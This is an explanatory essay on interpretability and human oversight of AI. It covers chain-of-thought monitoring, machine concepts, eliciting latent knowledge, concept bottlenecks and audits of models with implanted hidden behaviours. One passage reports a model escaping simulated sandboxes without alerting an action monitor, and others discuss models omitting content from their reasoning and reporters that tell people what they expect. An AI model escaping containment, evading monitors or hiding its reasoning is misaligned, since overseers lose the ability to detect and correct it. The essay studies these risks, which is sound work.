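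Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their weakness at this as reassuring. By December, the UK institute found that recent models could more often leave out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

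Developers report similar changes. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra as saying that the model's reasoning now contains less evidence of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that reading the reasoning was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now". Watching a model's actions instead is also becoming less reliable. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the developers' safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

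### Designing for reasoning that a model may not need

A design that relies on written reasoning is safest when the model can't do the task without writing it. Developers can test this by blocking the reasoning and measuring how well the model still does. Suppose the allocator makes good decisions in 91% of past cases when it writes its reasoning and 90% when it doesn't. The text then contributes almost nothing to the decisions, so the manager has little reason to trust it to explain them. If the rate fell to 60% without writing, many of the good decisions would depend on the text, although it could still leave out an influence such as the senior doctor's comment.

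The allocator would probably fail this test with a model like Astra. A ward manager might take three minutes to allocate the single room, and Astra silently solves mathematics problems that take far longer, though the two kinds of task may not be comparable. A system that passes the test may fail after its developers switch to a newer model, so they would need to repeat it with every upgrade. For now, monitoring is better suited to long investigations. The UK institute still considers it useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

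Designers can also make the decision depend on what is written by dividing the system into modules. One model could write down a few facts from the patient's record, including the date of the latest flu test, and a separate program that sees only those facts would decide about the room. This design has the strengths and limits of a concept bottleneck, plus the risk that the first model chooses its facts to suit a decision it has already reached. An engineer would therefore need to compare the facts with the record.

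## What if the system uses concepts that people lack?

A model can write down the facts behind a decision only if those facts have names. Suppose the bed allocator predicts flu partly from a combination of pulse, blood count and time of arrival that no doctor has grouped together. The screen might show this as "early infection", but that label would include some patients without the combination and exclude some with it. The ward manager would sometimes misjudge what the allocator is about to do as a result.

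Mismatches like this occur in real models. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined features that seem to represent the first letter of a token. Depending on the letter, each also covered 25–90% of tokens with that letter in second place, but only 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place. "Has this letter near the start" describes these features better, though English has no word for it. According to the paper, whether a feature seems to mix several meanings also depends on which human concepts people compare it with.

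Barez and colleagues count a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept even if people have no natural description for it. They note that most research has looked at concepts people readily understand.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems divide up the world differently and need new words to communicate. One example is a unit in an OpenAI model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron". It tracked sentiment reasonably well, but the familiar name encourages people to assume it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new name would remind them to find out where the two differ.

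Their method also gives the model a new word. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers add one token and place it in ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each prompt with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't, then adjust the new embedding until the first kind of answer becomes more probable. Because they change nothing else, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

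The researchers taught three such words to a version of Google's Gemma. Two of them carried human concepts to the model:

- **Length.** Gemma never met the requested lengths (400–600 or 600–1,000 words) on the test questions. With a new word in place of "ensure", many more answers did.
- **Diversity.** Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by repeated guessing. Random guessing succeeds within 10 tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. A word for "different from your last answer" raised its chances sharply.

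The third word was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Prompts for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, while prompts for "extremely not" good answers produced refusals and an average of 3.2. The result is modest because people could have read the scores and learned that Gemma rates refusals low.

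A follow-up tested the method more thoroughly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and measured

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences. Across all seven words, the average share of the gap closed was 92%.

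The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. To test a reply, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the behaviour stayed the same. One of the synonyms Gemma offered for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. As a report, "lack" is causally faithful because it makes answers shorter, but it isn't semantically faithful because no reader would take it to mean "short".

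Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the new words. This seems to support an objection that the 2025 position paper discusses, that existing words are enough if people use more of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a long description is hard to combine with other words, just as "courthouse" would be hard to coin without "house". But the experiment can't settle whether existing words are enough, because six of the seven concepts already had everyday names and the seventh was frequent use of the word "like". In addition, a stronger model wrote the long descriptions after reading Gemma's replies, so it may have picked up some of the behaviour from those replies.

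Later researchers have mostly used new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats them as a substitute for fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tie an unwanted trait to a new token during training and remove the token before release.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

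Chess offers a better test of whether people can learn a concept they lacked. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in it as follows:

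1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
2. **Find a direction.** For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero chose with sequences its search had rejected. They looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, for which v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected) at every step, where z is the network's activations. If the plan avoids something, the inequality is reversed.
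3. **Test whether it is teachable.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Test whether it is new.** They tried to rebuild each v from the patterns of activations that human games produce, and again from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

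About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. In the third step, an earlier version of AlphaZero that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than one that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the patterns it learned were more specific than good play in general.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn three or four concepts each. They attempted about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

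| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here follow from the counts. The paper prints 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 out of 16.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because changes this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the error.

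It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves, though top players do this anyway. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about the concepts they were later tested on. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to show whether the players learned the concepts or just looked for stranger moves.

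One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster's score on puzzles of this type rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. The researchers describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not fully capture it.

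The study suggests that people can learn some machine concepts from examples when words are inadequate. But its students were among the best in the world at the task and spent a long time on each position. A ward manager with 200 recommendations a day couldn't learn the allocator's concepts that way.

### The guarded diamond

People often don't need to understand a system's concepts because they only want the answer to an ordinary question, such as whether a patient's flu test is current. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why even that answer may be hard to get.

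"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan could make the video look good by letting a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations, so the system contains the information that the diamond is gone.

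The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter trains on those. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
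- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| Case | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing picture of it | No | No | Yes |

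Both reporters have the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel a few training cases, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the video, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

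The remedy fails if the reporter simulates a better observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, because the operator can only use tricks that a person could think of. But the AI system might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody knows. That observer would then find nothing wrong, so the reporter would say the diamond is safe.

A more ambitious remedy is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best and use it to label the cases. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", so people couldn't use it to answer the question without working out how the system's concepts correspond to their own.

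This is a worst-case argument, since Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any plausible case that defeats it. It shows that honest reporting isn't guaranteed, but experiments are needed to find out whether real training usually produces honest reporting or human simulators. Activation translators have the same weakness because they also learn from questions whose answers people know.

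Later proposals try to separate the two reporters. The Alignment Research Center, which made the original argument, describes one strategy in *ELK prize results*. It compares pairs of worlds that produce identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by changing its answers in response to an irrelevant hidden detail.

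*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality and tells it which quality to expect. When people use the model, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that models often contain the relevant knowledge before they state it reliably. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in their activations that track truth. But no ideal evaluator labelled any training data, so the model must extrapolate to what one would accept. It might learn to satisfy a more demanding person who lacks the same facts as the real evaluators.

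### Do capable systems converge on human concepts?

These problems would matter less if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts as people. They might, because both learn about the same world, so the distinctions that help one predict it should often help the other.

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence on this question, because it was trained without human games and wasn't rewarded for playing like a human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that probes could accurately detect many human chess concepts in its network. A separate method that didn't start from a list of human concepts also found several patterns that people could interpret.

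Madsen and colleagues found in August 2026 that language models with a concept layer matched human concepts better with scale. This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't make human concepts harder to build in. It is weaker evidence for convergence, because training rewarded these models for matching the concepts. To test convergence, researchers would have to check whether ordinary models come closer to human concepts as they grow, without that reward. A better match for Steerling-8B's named concepts also doesn't show that people would recognise its unnamed ones.

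*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports contrasting results from a different chess model, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Alternatively, these layers may keep only what they need to choose a move, or may store the human concepts in a form that the tests couldn't detect.

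Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They think a system approaching human ability may come to share more human concepts, but one that surpasses people must be using something they don't yet understand. That doesn't quite follow, since a system could also surpass people by applying familiar concepts faster and more accurately. The two AlphaZero studies suggest that the system uses many concepts that people share and a smaller number that they lack.

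An AI system is probably more likely to develop some human concepts than others. Any system that predicts illness well has a reason to represent fever. It has less reason to represent "easy to understand" or "undignified" the way people do, because those concepts depend on what people are like and what they care about. A report on a hospital's decisions needs both kinds of concept.

### Whose concepts?

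Even a system that uses only human concepts must use some particular person's version of them. Shani distinguishes between concepts that designers impose, for example from an expert's list, and concepts that a model derives from its training. Imposed concepts may be easier to understand but can limit what the model discovers, while derived ones may capture real regularities that don't match human categories. Shani argues that the right balance depends on what the model is for, and that developers seldom make the choice explicit.

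Designers who choose human concepts must still decide whose concepts to use. Suppose the bed allocator has a concept called "ready to leave", which it uses to forecast how many beds will be free. Doctors label 12 of the 40 patients on a ward as ready because they are medically stable. The patients and their families would label only 8 as ready, because they also consider whether the patient can climb the stairs at home and whether anyone will be there to help. Both groups consider 7 of the patients ready, but only the doctors consider another 5 ready, and only the patients and families consider 1 other ready.

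An allocator trained on the doctors' labels could pass every test of faithfulness while using "ready to leave" as doctors do. But a patient who can't manage the stairs would see "ready to leave" on her record and find no variable she could correct. Adapting the report to her by explaining the doctors' concept more simply would still leave out her reason for disagreeing.

The hospital could replace the concept with two, "medically stable" and "can manage at home", and ask the patient or her family about the second. The allocator's report would then show where the two groups disagree, but the hospital would still have to collect the extra labels and decide how much weight to give each answer. Patients also have less time and influence than doctors when developers draw up the list of concepts.

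Leaving the choice to the model wouldn't avoid the problem. A model that learned its own concepts might learn "likely to be back within a week" because it forecasts free beds better than either group's idea of readiness. That could be useful to the hospital, but the model would have learned it from past decisions about which patients to send home or readmit. If the hospital used to turn away some patients who tried to come back, the model would count them as successful discharges. Steerling-8B's list of concepts also reflects existing documents, and neither experts nor the people its outputs might affect chose what to include.

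## Do people judge and act better with these interfaces?

A report can match the computation exactly without changing people's decisions, though designers usually hope it will. *Designing Transparent AI*, a set of design principles from Microsoft by Sethumadhavan and Levulis, advises telling people how an AI system works because they then tend to trust and rely on it more appropriately. It also warns against overloading people and recommends testing each method on users.

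"Better" can mean at least three things in such a test: whether the ward manager can predict what the bed allocator will do (understanding), how much confidence the manager has in it (trust), and how often the manager's final choice is right (decision quality). A manager might understand why the allocator is holding a room, and trust it, but still make the wrong choice because they didn't notice that the flu test is a week old.

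People can also understand a model to different degrees. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) distinguishes predicting a model's output from predicting how the output would change if an input changed. Predicting the change is easier, and Weld considers it the better measure of understanding. For example, a manager may know that a negative test would sharply lower the probability of flu but be unable to calculate that probability.

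### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. The predictions were the same in every version for all but one apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from the presentation.

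People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in their model (0.25 points on a five-point scale). Following it more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

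The researchers then tested whether people would catch a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 to its price estimate for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, it therefore added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want. People who could see the model's workings corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

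The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and they corrected the model more. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings did worse again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual combination.

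The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and experts might do better. The researchers used the visible amounts to work out which apartment the model would get wrong. Seeing how a model works may therefore help someone looking for faults more than someone making one decision after another.

Charts of an agent's goals also improved people's understanding of the agent more than their predictions of its actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which of four objects it would attack. They then saw its choice along with bars showing the value it gave to each goal, maps showing which parts of the game affected those values, both, or neither.

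At the end, people described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both the bars and the maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which predicted a penalty for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars.

But no group got better at predicting the agent's moves as the game went on. When the agent made counter-intuitive choices, every group did worse than random guessing. On three decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with no explanation made the best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One person in that group tried to consider everything on the screen, while someone with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would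 attack the weakest enemy.

### Explanations that persuade

Weld cites psychological research in which people considered a statement more likely to be true simply because someone had given an explanation for it. When people work with AI, this can cause overreliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

Early studies seemed to show that an AI's explanations helped people make decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often, without understanding its explanations. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

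Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer.

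People judging the beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlighted evidence for its answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

A small change in overall accuracy can result from two larger changes that partly cancel out. In an invented example, an AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. Without explanations, people accept 80 of its right answers and reject 9 of its 16 wrong ones, so they make 89 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 82 right answers but reject only 6 wrong ones, so they make 88. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations had this effect on the beer reviews and the logic questions, making people more accurate when the AI was right and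 less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw the evidence for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's errors and become more sceptical.

The researchers also showed people evidence for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve, perhaps because people who doubted the AI's answer couldn't always work out the right one.

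### When checking is easier than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

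In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. A second experiment with 114 people confirmed the reduction. The highlighted route helped most when the task was hard, because following it was much easier than searching the maze.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Some people got the same route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow. They relied on wrong answers about as much as people who had no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the improvement over the other versions was large.

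People also checked more when they had more to gain. In the experiment with 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. As with the earlier rule for when a full report is worth reading, the benefit of checking can be compared with the time it takes. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, checking earns an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, that justifies up to 30 seconds of checking at the higher rate and less than a second at the lower one.

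The same calculation suggests that people may check less as AI systems improve. If the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, checking is worth 1.5 seconds even at the higher rate. Checking less would be reasonable for mazes, but not in a hospital, where a rare mistake could harm someone.

The maze explanations were unusually good because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The report "Keeping this room for a patient who probably has flu" gives the ward manager nothing comparable to check. If it added "based on a positive test nine days ago", with the date in red, the manager would see the allocator's mistake at a glance. But designers can highlight only the mistakes they anticipate, and people can notice the others only if the report includes enough of the evidence.

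### People correcting concepts

Concept bottlenecks seem to meet both conditions, because a person can check a short list of concepts and correct any that are wrong. In the simulations described earlier, supplying the correct values often improved the models' answers a good deal, but studies with people have found smaller benefits.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose 10 skin images each. They got a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, which was right on about 70% of these images. The seven who edited the model's concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who didn't were right 78.0%. With so few people, the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

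The interface let doctors correct the model's concepts. Their edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, apparently because the model gave the concepts different weights from the ones the doctors had in mind.

On images where the doctors edited a concept, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the doctors bring their trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But the doctors may have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

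The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play the card game Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, people who saw the concepts made good moves 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Editing the concepts brought no significant further gain, and fewer than half of the people who could edit them did so.

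*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. In it, 363 people tried to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and another 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged 10 items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right.

| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
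|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This difference was significant only for the version without editing.

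People mostly edited the concepts that needed it. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They were right about 88% of the birds when they edited a concept and 79% when they didn't. Editing made no difference in the email task, perhaps because the concepts were less clear. People can easily see whether a bird has a striped chest, but they may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone".

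About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, accuracy in the editable sparrow group was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because the people who chose to edit may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out people who never edited brought no improvement in the email task. That supports their argument but doesn't settle it, since careful people may have an advantage only when the concepts are easy to check.

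Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, people who edited concepts agreed less strongly that the model could outperform a novice. In the sparrow task, their median rating was 4, compared with 5 for people who saw only the answer. Those who edited concepts had seen the model make mistakes, and they also made more accurate decisions, so their lower rating doesn't mean the interface failed.

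### Reviewing an agent's plans and actions

Checking an agent's work takes longer than checking six concepts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some could edit its plan, some could correct its actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the study is more informative about the supervisors than about the agent.

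Being involved in the work didn't help people judge when to trust a plan. In all four groups, their trust matched the plan's quality in about half of cases. They trusted most plans, so they were usually right about the good ones. For the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust was appropriate in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group.

Involving people also did little to improve results overall. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly without help and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions, and people found the extra work demanding. Involvement helped more on one task, where the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded in 6% of cases when nobody could intervene and in 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions. They could compare the itinerary with the written request and fix the mistake directly,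 though most still didn't.

More recently, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check an agent's actions afterwards. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, using the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. In the first, employees of a technology company gave the agent several tasks and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

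The agent's log was long and repetitive, and it could be wrong. In one case, a person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed that it had added only two.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. An overview of the steps can encourage this mistake, because the agent may carry out a step badly even when the plan is sensible.

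For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster by 0.65 standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When people using the interface missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

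A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is still a concern, because a confident person is less likely to look again or ask a colleague. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the new interface would have looked like a success.

Outside the laboratory, people probably check less carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several studies. Four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced. In interviews, 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. Another study compared ways of supervising agents that use a computer. The method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than it affected whether they could correct it.

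An approval button is therefore unlikely to protect the hospital's patients unless the manager has time to examine the evidence for and against the riskiest decisions.

### Auditing with and without internal tools

Auditors have more time than a ward manager and may be able to use tools that read a model's activations. Researchers often test such tools on models trained to have a hidden habit, as in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. In much of the recent work, an AI agent does the investigating.

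*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator one tool at a time in addition to ordinary chat with the model. The investigator succeeded if any of its 10 guesses about the model's hidden behaviour was right. The three best tools worked only with the model's text. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of cases with a tool that had the model continue a piece of text, and in 53.2% and 51.6% with the other two. Tools that read the model's activations did worse, although they improved on ordinary chat for some models.

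This is evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't always improve an audit. It is weaker evidence about human auditors, who can't read as many transcripts as an AI investigator and may gain more from a tool that narrows the search. They may also be more easily persuaded by a fluent but false description of an activation.

The hidden habits are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* notes that researchers create them with narrow extra training, that the results can depend heavily on how they do this training, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A hospital's auditor, for example, would look for something like the allocator's use of old flu tests, which nobody put there on purpose.
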